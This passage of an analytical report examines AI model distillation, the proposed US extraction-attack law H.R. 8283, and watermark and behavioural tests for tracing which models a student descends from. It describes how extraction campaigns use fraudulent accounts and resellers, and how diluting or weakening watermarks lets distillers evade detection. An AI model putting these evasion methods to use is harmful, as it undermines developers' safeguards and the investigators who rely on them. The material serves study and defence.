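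According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the administration has committed to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, and work with them on best practices. It will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments do not make distillation an offence or give B or C a new duty, but they could affect C indirectly. The State Department reportedly told diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Once public, such warnings make it harder for later users to say that they had no reason to know.

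A bill in Congress would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. At least one of three further conditions must hold. The querying must:

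- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
- violate terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The closed model must have an American owner. Training is exempt if it complies with the owner's terms or if the owner has expressly authorised it. B meets all three conditions, although one would be enough.

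The bill sets no standard of proof. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of State must complete an assessment determining which foreign entities have carried out attacks. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from "the totality of circumstances", including the volume and timing of the queries, whether they concentrate on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether the activity matches the development schedule of another model. These are sensible signs of a campaign, but a company that tests A's model heavily before launching its own product could produce much the same pattern.

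The consequences come in three forms, and the differences between them matter for the argument about the bill:

| Consequence | Who decides | Is it mandatory? | Which attacks count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Secretary of State | Yes, once an assessment identifies the entity | Those in the year before the assessment |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies, by majority vote | The vote is, but a listing is not | Those after the first assessment |
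| Block on the company's property and transactions within American reach | The President | No | Earlier and later ones |

The bill therefore does not require an Entity List vote on campaigns that companies have already reported, though officials can list the companies that ran them under existing law. The penalties for breaking a block apply to whoever deals with the blocked company, and under existing sanctions law they include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

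### Does H.R. 8283 reach C?

As introduced, the bill does not apply to an independent C, whether or not C knew what B had done. The bill covers closed models with American owners, and C queried B's model, which is open-weight and belongs to a Chinese company. C also used no false credentials and bypassed no controls, and no terms restricted its access to B's model, which is under the MIT licence. These facts weigh against the argument a prosecutor might make, that C extracted A's capabilities indirectly through B.

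C is also American, and the bill applies only to foreign persons. For the same reason, the bill does not cover an American company that distils a competitor directly, which Musk testified xAI had partly done to OpenAI.

If C were foreign, the bill could still cover it through either of two links to B. The Entity List vote covers affiliates, which the bill defines by ownership of 50% or more, so B could not avoid it by moving its next model into a subsidiary. The public list covers those who "directed" attacks as well as those who conducted them. Neither provision depends on whether C trained its model on B's. A foreign C with no such link could distil B's model every month without committing an attack.

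The bill covers resellers who knowingly provide accounts to companies in restricted countries. It is less clear whether it covers a developer who buys a reseller's logs. The developer wanted training data but made no queries, and the customers who made them may have wanted only help with their homework. Officials could try to show that the developer directed the operation, but buying existing logs looks more like C's conduct than B's.

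Sanctions on B could still disrupt C's business. If the President blocked B's property, an American company C could no longer buy support or API access from B. Just Security expects American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models to face hard questions, even if the licences are permissive. It recommends transition periods and general exemptions to limit the damage. These effects would come from C's dealings with B, so they would not extend to a company that deals only with C.

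Congress could write a law that does reach C. Under the Lacey Act, an American who buys timber that was cut illegally abroad can be liable, even several sales later, if they would have known of the illegality had they taken due care. A comparable rule for AI could forbid companies to train on a model that they know, or should know, came from an extraction attack. The government would still have to prove where B's model came from and what C knew. The rule would also burden American developers, many of whom use Chinese open-weight models as teachers.

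### Private terms and federal sanctions

The main objection to H.R. 8283 concerns its third condition. The Center for Data Innovation calls the bill a good vehicle but says it defines extraction too broadly because it relies so heavily on breaches of terms of service. A Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises concerns and may hinder innovation") (何, 2026), describes the objection in more detail. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so they are an unclear basis for federal sanctions. The report recommends a narrower test requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

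The wording of the bill supports the objection. It sets no minimum number of queries, and it treats any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever that person lives. So a Norwegian student would carry out a model extraction attack by opening an account honestly, collecting a thousand answers and training a small model in breach of A's terms. If A then changed its terms to allow such projects, another student could do the same thing without carrying out an attack. A could also authorise one competitor to distil its model and refuse another, and so decide which of them the government may punish.

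The bill also does not require A's terms to be enforceable. Even if a court refused to apply A's ban because copyright law preempts it, the Secretary of State could still put someone on the list for breaking it. Henderson and Lemley urged policymakers to be cautious about relying on these terms before courts had tested them, in part because the terms can discourage good-faith research and restrict competition.

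Supporters emphasize the scale of the threat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says it closes a loophole that lets China get around AI chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely. These are reasons to act against B, but they do not explain why a breach of terms without fraud should be enough.

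The bill's text contains a partial answer. The third condition applies only to terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to build other models, and the bill describes authorised training as legitimate research. Just Security adds a better answer, which is that the sanctions are discretionary. The President "may" block a company's property and can hold back if the company changes its conduct. An administration is unlikely to use that power against a Norwegian student.

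Although sanctions are discretionary, the Secretary of State must publicly list any foreign entity that an assessment identifies as having carried out an attack in the past year, and the bill provides no hearing beforehand. The evidence may come largely from the company that made the accusation, which can refuse to let the government publish any confidential information it supplied. Just Security points out that existing sanctions also rest on undisclosed evidence, and that the bill's unclassified reports to Congress would make more of it public. Those reports would disclose the overall findings, but a listed company could still be unable to see the case against it. The Taiwanese report proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name, which would solve most of this problem.

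Supporters of the bill would give up little by requiring fraud as well as extraction. B used false names, and Anthropic says the companies behind the campaigns that prompted the bill did too. The narrower test would not cover an honest customer who breaks A's terms, or a foreign company that distils A's model at large scale under its own name. But A can identify that company, close its account and sue it.

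The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April 2026. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, gives the vote as 43 to 0 and lists passage by the full House as pending. Huizenga has also tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill. At the start of December 2026 the bill remains a proposal, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it, alone or within another bill, before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

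A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, relies on voluntary standards instead of sanctions. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to an October report, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Its sponsors are the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides. Harrigan argues that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies by spending 5 to 10% as much, then overtake them if the American market falters.

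The standards would help A protect its model but would place no duties on C. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. That definition could matter more than the voluntary advice if courts or agencies later adopted it. A definition based on fraudulent access would cover B but not C, while one based on where a model's abilities came from could include C.

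| Rule | What triggers it | How far down the chain it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's terms of service | Breach by someone who accepted them | B |
| Licence clause on distilled descendants | Training on the outputs of a model under that licence | Each developer who accepted the licence |
| Copyright | Copying protected wording or code | Any generation in principle, but probably nobody here |
| Trade secret law | Acquiring or using a secret with reason to know that someone obtained it improperly | Any generation that knew, unless publication has ended the secrecy |
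| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting past access controls, possibly including a ban | B and anyone who conspired with B |
| FTC deletion order | Unfair or deceptive conduct by the company itself | The company in the order, so C only for its own conduct |
| NSTM-4 | Nothing, as it only instructs federal agencies | Nobody |
| H.R. 8283, as introduced (not law) | Unauthorised extraction from a closed American model by a foreign entity | B, its account resellers and, for the Entity List, affiliates with at least 50% common ownership |
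| AI Cyber Defense Act (not law) | Nothing, as its standards would be voluntary | Nobody |

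## Can anyone prove which models a distilled model descends from?

Investigators can sometimes show that a student model was trained directly on a particular teacher's text, especially if the teacher's developer planned for such a test. They have much less evidence for later generations, such as the model made by C, the start-up that distilled B's copy of A's model. Applying a rule on ancestry to C would require proof that its model descends from A's.

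There are two kinds of test. Watermark tests look for a statistical pattern that the teacher's developer planted in the teacher's text using a secret key. Behavioural tests look for the teacher's usual patterns of expression, so the developer does not need to plant anything.

### Planting a pattern in the teacher's text

A watermark makes the software's normally random choice of each token depend on a secret key. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For each candidate token v, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number R(v) between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same number. The software then picks the token with the highest R(v)^(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the model's probability for v.

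In the earlier example, the model gives 70% to "therefore" and 20% to "so". If the key yields 0.5 for "therefore" and 0.9 for "so", the results are 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.37 and 0.9^(1/0.2) = 0.59, and "so" is chosen because its result is higher. The key yields different numbers after different preceding words, and over many keys "therefore" is still chosen 70% of the time. The text reads normally, but the key's numbers for its tokens are suspiciously high.

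To check a passage, the key holder recomputes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. The "so" in the example contributes 2.3. Over hundreds of tokens, the excess over that average can become too large to explain by chance. It builds up only where the model had a real choice of words, since the key hardly ever changes the outcome when one token has a 99% probability.

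### Finding the pattern in a student

Because the numbers depend only on the key and the last few tokens, the key makes the same next token more likely whenever those few tokens recur. A student that trains on thousands of watermarked answers learns these biases along with the mathematics, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve maths problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 2,352 of its watermarked solutions. The student's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. They then fed the same solutions back into the student and used the watermark key to score the token it rated most likely at each position. If the student had never trained on the watermarked text, the chance of a result at least this strong (the p-value) would be 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

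This is extremely strong statistical evidence, but the testers had the exact training text and the student's prediction at every position. The teacher's developer might find the text in its own logs if it has identified the distiller's accounts, and anyone can get predictions from an open-weight student. If the student is closed and its maker bought the text from an unknown reseller, the developer has neither the text nor the predictions.

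Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, tackled the harder case, in which the tester sees only the suspect model's answers. They asked the suspect about 1,900 maths questions. They then took a separate small model, briefly trained on unwatermarked answers from the same teacher, and computed how its parameters would have to change to make each of the suspect's answers more likely. They did the same for text that the teacher wrote under its real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that text from ordinary models also produces, they ranked the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining change matched the suspect's. If the suspect never trained on the watermarked text, the real key has one chance in 1,000 of ranking first.

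They trained 50 students from each of 24 base models, or 1,200 in total, and repeated this for three versions of the watermark. The versions differ in how many preceding tokens set the key's numbers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test and the best earlier one caught these shares of the students:

| Preceding tokens used | New test | Earlier test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
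| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Detection gets harder with more preceding tokens because a given run of three tokens recurs less often than a single token, so the student has fewer chances to learn each leaning. But using only one token makes the teacher's text repetitive, because the same context recurs often.

Most of the students that evaded the test had learned little, which broadly supports Chang and colleagues' conclusion that evading it means giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile. Students trained from one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, were an exception. They solved 87% of the school maths problems, yet the three-token test detected only 24% of these students. It detected 92% of those trained from the instruction-tuned version.

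Dilution is a bigger problem. When 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark, the test did no better than chance, while at 75% it caught more than nine in ten students at a false-positive rate of 1%. The tester also has to ask about the subject the student was distilled on. Students distilled on maths mostly went undetected when the questions were about code or general conversation, so a negative result in one subject does not rule out distillation. Mild compression of the student and further reinforcement learning left the trace largely intact. But distillers can weaken watermarks, in some cases until the trace no longer shows in the student's text, though it remains in the weights.

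### Marks made for students to learn

A watermark designed to identify text may not be one that students learn well. In one common scheme, the key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half after each pair of tokens, and the teacher favours green tokens. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) changes the size of this push, concentrating it on tokens that a student is likely to adopt. The method runs a stand-in for the unknown student alongside the teacher and pushes each token v by an amount proportional to q(v) × (G − L). Here q(v) is the stand-in's probability for v, G is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.005.

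When both methods left the teacher equally accurate on school maths, the ordinary method gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new one 0.01. Stronger marks make the answers worse. In one comparison at high strength, the teacher solved 52% of problems with the new method and 47% with the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues therefore expect developers to mark only requests that they suspect of distillation, so honest customers who look suspicious would get worse answers.

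A mark can reach a student that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that only grade a student's own answers. The teacher favours one of two equally good approaches, such as top-down over bottom-up programming, by adding or subtracting 5% of the maximum score. Students trained on these grades came to use the favoured approaches more often. The audit detected all eight marked students, which a search for watermarked text alone would have missed, and cleared all 40 unrelated models.

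### Tests that need no planted signal

If the teacher carried no watermark, investigators can only use the student model's behaviour to identify it. They can measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text, but some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues correct for this by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the same model or a close relative from before the suspected distillation.

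Let ℓ be a model's average value of −log(probability) per token on a teacher's answer, so that a lower ℓ means better prediction. The score for that answer is ℓ(checkpoint) − ℓ(student), which measures how much better the student predicts the text than the checkpoint does. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate teacher | ℓ(checkpoint) | ℓ(student) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
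| Y | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The student predicts Y's text better than X's, but so did the checkpoint. The student's improvement over the checkpoint is six times as large on X's text as on Y's, which points to X as the teacher. In the experiments, prediction without this correction never picked the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, while the corrected score picked it for all 19 students that had benefited from distillation. For one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven known R1 students, although the testers didn't know the training prompts for most of those students.

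Those results assume that the true teacher is on the list. Deciding whether a model was distilled from any listed teacher is harder, because the test then needs a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. With that threshold, the test flagged only 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B's answers contain no long reasoning and left a fainter trace.

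The test produced no false alarms when the researchers set its threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set it without that teacher's students and then removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in five of 19 cases. This complicates enforcement because investigators who suspect that a new closed model is the teacher may have no confirmed students of that model to use in setting the threshold.

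The method also depends on the teacher's written reasoning. With only R1's final answers, the method's accuracy in identifying R1 fell to zero. The test is therefore weakest for closed models with hidden reasoning, whose owners complain most about distillation. Those owners could, however, run the test on their own models' full reasoning. The experiments covered only one teacher per student and the last stage of training. If one model wrote the data and another rewrote it, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their test would identify.

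Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, set their threshold differently, by training 50 comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checking which group the suspect resembled. Evidence from any single question was weak, but adding it up over 500 questions separated the groups completely. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-positive rate of about 2%. However, it assumes that the auditor knows some of the questions the suspect trained on and can copy its training procedure. Training 100 comparison models is also very expensive for models near the frontier, though cheap at 3 billion parameters.

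### What a positive result is worth

The share of flagged models that really trained on a teacher's text depends partly on how many of the tested models did. A false-positive rate of 5% therefore does not mean that 95% of flagged models are guilty. Suppose investigators test 1,000 models, 50 of which are students of a particular teacher. *Watermark Basins* gives realistic figures for a strict test and a lenient one. The strict test catches 45% of students with 0.1% false positives. The lenient test catches 96% with 5% false positives, as measured for students of GPT-OSS-120B.

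| | Strict test | Lenient test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students correctly flagged, out of 50 | about 22 | 48 |
| Other models wrongly flagged, out of 950 | about 1 | about 48 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96% | 50% |

An accusation based on the lenient test alone is as reliable as a coin toss. A positive result on the strict test is good evidence, but the test misses more than half the students, so a negative result doesn't prove a company's innocence.

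If a fraction d of the models are students and the test flags a fraction t of students and a fraction f of other models, the share of flags that are correct is dt / (dt + (1 − d)f). If only five of the 1,000 models are students, that share falls to 69% for the strict test and 9% for the lenient one. If investigators already have evidence, such as suspicious account activity, that gives a 50% chance that a model is a student, a flag from the lenient test raises the probability to 95%. A lenient test is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion but nearly useless for scanning every model on a public site.

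Testing each model against several teachers produces more false positives. With ten teachers and independent errors, the lenient test would flag about 380 of the 950 innocent models at least once, and the strict test would flag nine or ten.

### After the first student

The watermark results above come from students trained directly on marked text. B's model would generate text without A's key, so its text would carry only the slight bias it had picked up in training. C's student would have to learn the bias from that text.

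The detection formula from *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* shows how quickly this could become a problem. If half of all tokens are green and a student picks green ones a fraction g of the time over n different contexts, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). Suppose the first student picks green tokens 52% of the time and each later generation keeps half of the excess over 50%. The number of contexts needed to reach a p-value of 0.001 is then:

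| Generation | Share of green tokens | Contexts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 8,600 |
| 2 | 51% | 35,000 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 138,000 |
| 4 | 50.25% | 553,000 |
| 5 | 50.125% | 2.2 million |

Each time the trace halves, the test needs four times as many contexts. But each context requires only one token, so testing an open-weight model on two million contexts is feasible. On these assumptions, fading alone would take several generations to hide the original teacher. The halving rate is invented, however, and a developer who mixed in other data would probably dilute the trace much faster.

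Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a planted preference, instead of a watermark, over ten generations of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples until it named the owl whenever they asked it to choose an animal. They then had it continue 30,000 number sequences, deleted every reply containing anything but digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each student then produced the number sequences for the next, and only the first model trained on the word "owl".

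Across three chains, the first model mentioned owls in every answer, its direct students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original, untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average.

At least one trace has survived more than a few rounds of distillation, but under conditions much more favorable than those in a real chain. Every student started from the same base model, whereas R1's descendants started from Qwen, Llama and others. Earlier attempts to pass such preferences between different models through number sequences mostly failed. Vo and colleagues used fine-tuning that changes relatively few parameters, and other researchers have found that the effect disappears when all of them change. No student trained on data from outside the chain. The team also picked two of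 the three starting models because an unusually large share of their number sequences passed the filter. In a further chain, where nearly all the replies failed the filter, the preference disappeared.

A distilled model can also carry a trace that its outputs don't reveal. When the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before each conversation), the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving models, but an investigator could measure this only with the weights and a copy of the first teacher or its equivalents.

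### Copying, descent and accidental contact

Even if a watermark survived from A's model through B's to C's, it would show only that C's model had learned, directly or indirectly, from A's text. It would not show whether C had collected that text itself, used B's model, or downloaded a public dataset. The watermark's strength wouldn't settle this either, because a faint watermark could come from a distant ancestor or from a small share of direct copying. Under most of the rules that might apply to C, whether it did anything wrong depends on how it got the text.

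Behavioural tests also have trouble distinguishing related models. When Rawat and colleagues examined OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the most likely teachers included R1. R1 may have learned from OpenAI's o1, so the match could mean that GPT-OSS learned from R1 or that both learned from o1. The result was also uncertain because the closest earlier OpenAI model with public weights was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. A watermark avoids the confusion between related teachers because each teacher has its own key.

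| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Other explanations to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company copied the teacher directly | Account and payment records, together with training logs | Someone else used the accounts, or the company never trained on what it collected |
| The model descends from the teacher | A watermark trace, a strong behavioural match or the developers' own documentation | For a behavioural match, a common ancestor |
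| The model met the teacher's text by accident | Web pages in the training data that contain the text, and no sign of targeted collection | A developer deliberately gathered AI answers from the web |

DeepSeek says the OpenAI answers in its training data got there by accident. In the experiment, a 10% share of marked text left no detectable trace, which suggests that stray web pages would rarely trigger the strict test. But that experiment involved fine-tuning on 1,900 answers, and web text enters a model much earlier, among trillions of other tokens. A more sensitive test might also pick up smaller shares.

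### The accusations of 2026

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and for most of these companies they named the teacher models and the student model.

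Some of these pairings don't fit the calendar. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. V3 first came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed teachers came out later:

| Teacher listed for DeepSeek | Release | Available before R1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
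| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product name. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, which could explain the teachers from that spring. Those updates can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out around the end of September. The advisory also lists Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, among the models that MiniMax distilled to improve M2, but M2 was already available in October, so MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro only for a later version.

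This means that the advisory can't be used to trace which models descend from which. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list, or recorded which models a company queried and assumed that the answers went into its best-known product. But none of this shows that the companies are innocent. GPT-4o was available in time for R1, and the dates given for StepFun are consistent.

GPT-oss-20b, one of the teachers listed for Moonshot, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its outputs without opening an account, so it is an odd entry in a list of attacks on "restricted proprietary functionalities". OpenAI also couldn't rely on a watermark in those outputs, because whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens.

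The agencies say the companies reached the American models through APIs, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions. Records of this access are better evidence of direct copying than any test of a finished model, because they can show who requested which answers. Investigators would still need a model test or the developer's training records to connect those answers to a particular student model.

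Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already made a statement about watermarks in July 2026. Outsiders could check a claim that a model carries an American watermark only if officials disclosed whose key matched, how strong the match was, and how many models and keys they had tried. Anthropic's public commitment to mark new Claude models began in August, so a watermark found in July would have had to come from another system, such as SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, or from an unannounced mark.

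### What Claude's watermarks could add

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may give future investigators more evidence, though it has little to do with distillation. It requires text generated by AI to be detectable as AI-generated. According to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, Anthropic was the first major laboratory to implement it, and many others have agreed to follow.

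Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking all text from Claude models launched since that date, and the company has extended the marks to many earlier models. The marks apply worldwide, including to text that customers get through the API or cloud providers. They are useful against distillers who hide behind resellers, because the text still carries the mark even when the reseller conceals who requested it.

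Li and colleagues identify Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID. When Chang and colleagues used SynthID with three preceding tokens, the strict test detected 78% of 50 students. Those students were all copies of one small model, and their teacher was an open-weight model that wrote out its full reasoning, so the rate for Claude could be quite different. One reason to expect a lower rate is that code is among the things distillers most want, and the watermark is weaker where the wording is fixed. Android Authority reports that Anthropic confirmed this weakness for code and factual passages.

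Access to the key is another constraint. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and some other organisations in a private preview. The detector checks whether a piece of text came from Claude, and the company warns that even a positive result "is not fully conclusive", since Claude may only have translated or corrected someone else's writing. Testing a student model requires a different method. The one in *Watermark Basins* needs fresh teacher text written under the real key and hundreds of decoy keys, which only Anthropic or someone it trusts could produce. Unless an independent laboratory gets that access, nobody outside the accuser's control will be able to test the claim.

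The marks also cannot settle disputes about students that trained on Claude's text before marking began, because that text had no marks to pass on. For newer models, accidental exposure will gradually become harder to rule out. People post Claude's answers on websites, and developers train on those websites, so more and more new models will have trained on marked text without any distillation. The watermark tests described above detect whether a model has trained on marked text at all, so a sensitive enough version could eventually flag most of the industry's models. To prove distillation, investigators will have to show that the trace in a suspect model is much stronger than in models that trained only on the ordinary web.

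## How much do later generations depend on new access to the strongest models?

Limits on access work without proof that one model was distilled from another. If company A keeps company B from collecting its next model's answers, B has nothing from that model to pass on to company C, and nobody has to trace C's model back to A's. The effect of these limits depends on how badly B and C need A's next model and whether A can keep B from collecting its answers.

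Suppose developer B needs three months to distil developer A's new model, and developer C needs two more to distil B's. C is then five months behind A. If A's safeguards delay B by another three months, C falls eight months behind, even if A doesn't know C exists. Distillation gets harder to prove with each generation, but delaying B still delays C by the same amount unless C finds another model to distil.

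### Old abilities and new ones

Some abilities have already spread permanently. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so developers can use it as a teacher for years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A new rule on access can only delay the spread of abilities that open models don't yet have.

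These lags arose while developers still had access to the strongest models, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if that access ended. In their September advisory, the American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, open models may be only three months behind partly because their developers could query the leading model.

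A delay helps a government worried about cyberattacks less than it helps a company selling the best model, because a model that can find software flaws today will still be able to find them next year. But the delay does give defenders time to repair their systems.

### A year without new teachers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

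If a developer with a 27-hour model lost all access to stronger ones and made no further progress, it would be about tenfold behind after a year. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models would double 3.3 times in that year and reach about 270 hours.

This overstates the effect of losing access, because developers also do their own research. Suppose the developer's time horizon keeps doubling without access, but every D months. After t months it has completed t/D doublings, which took the leaders only 3.6t/D months. Its lag has therefore grown by t(1 − 3.6/D) months. For a developer that starts level with the leaders, the position after a year is:

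| Doubling time without access | Developer's growth in a year | Leaders' advantage | Added lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.5 times | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 5 times | 8.4 months |
| No progress | None | 10 times | 12 months |

The value of D for a company like Moonshot is unknown and would depend heavily on its staff and computing power. METR's tasks may also make independence look easier than it is. Many of them have answers that software can check, so a developer can train on them with reinforcement learning and no teacher model. Losing access to the best judge could hurt a developer more on tasks where only a good judge can tell a strong answer from a weak one.

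### What a chain loses at each step

Later developers who cannot access the strongest models can still distill one another's models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME problems against 79.8% for its teacher, R1, or 91% of R1's score. If every later generation also scored 91% as high as its teacher, the fifth generation, counting this student as the first, would score about 50%. But much of the drop may come from the student's smaller size (32 billion parameters against R1's 671 billion). Later generations would not have to repeat that loss if they all stayed the same size.

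A chain of distilled models can even improve if each student is as large as its teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a series of image classifiers, each with the same design as its teacher. The students beat their teachers, though the gains levelled off after a few generations. Language models did worse when they learned only from text written by the previous model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real text, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round.

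The image classifiers always had the original photographs to learn from, while the text models had nothing from outside the chain. Developers of reasoning models are closer to the image classifiers' case in maths and code, because they can discard wrong answers before training, as DeepSeek did for R1's students. They have no comparable filter for judgement or style, so errors there could build up.

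The training method also affects what a student learns from its teacher. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token. Because this method requires the teacher's full probabilities, it suits C, which can download B's weights, better than B, which sees only A's text.

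The researchers invented facts to separate knowledge from skill. Each fact was a table giving a random digit for every pair of digits, so a model could answer only from memory. The student models began with 20 tables and could apply them one after another. One teacher knew those 20 tables and five more. Another knew only the original 20 but could solve branching problems, in which it had to work out separate parts and combine the results.

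Students easily learned their teacher's new skill but little of its new knowledge. On average across four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79% of branching problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. Students of the teacher with extra tables answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables and 0.5% of questions that chained them together. On real tests, the method raised maths scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not change recall of recent facts.

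The training objective was largely the cause. Ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, T(v). Tang and Yang's main method minimised Σ S(v) log(S(v)/T(v)), which weights each token by the student's probability, S(v). A correct digit that the student considers very unlikely therefore adds almost nothing to the sum. Switching to teacher-weighted training passed much more of the factual knowledge to the student.

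The experiment covers one step between models of the same design, so it does not show what survives after five steps. But it does suggest that C can acquire B's reasoning skill cheaply, and C can get many of the missing facts from the web, where no AI company controls access.

Research on distillation scaling laws, which predict a student's quality from its size, training data and teacher, suggests that a teacher mainly saves computing power. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beat ordinary training for a student of a given size only up to a certain amount of computing or data, after which ordinary training caught up. A stronger teacher could also produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them was too large. The students were language models trained from scratch on their teachers' full output probabilities, whereas the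 disputed campaigns collected text for fine-tuning, so the measured thresholds don't apply directly to Moonshot or Z.ai.

### When students overtake their teachers

Reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher, because it rewards correct results rather than matching the teacher's answers. DeepSeek applied it to V3's base model without first training on worked examples of reasoning, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from about 16% to over 70%.

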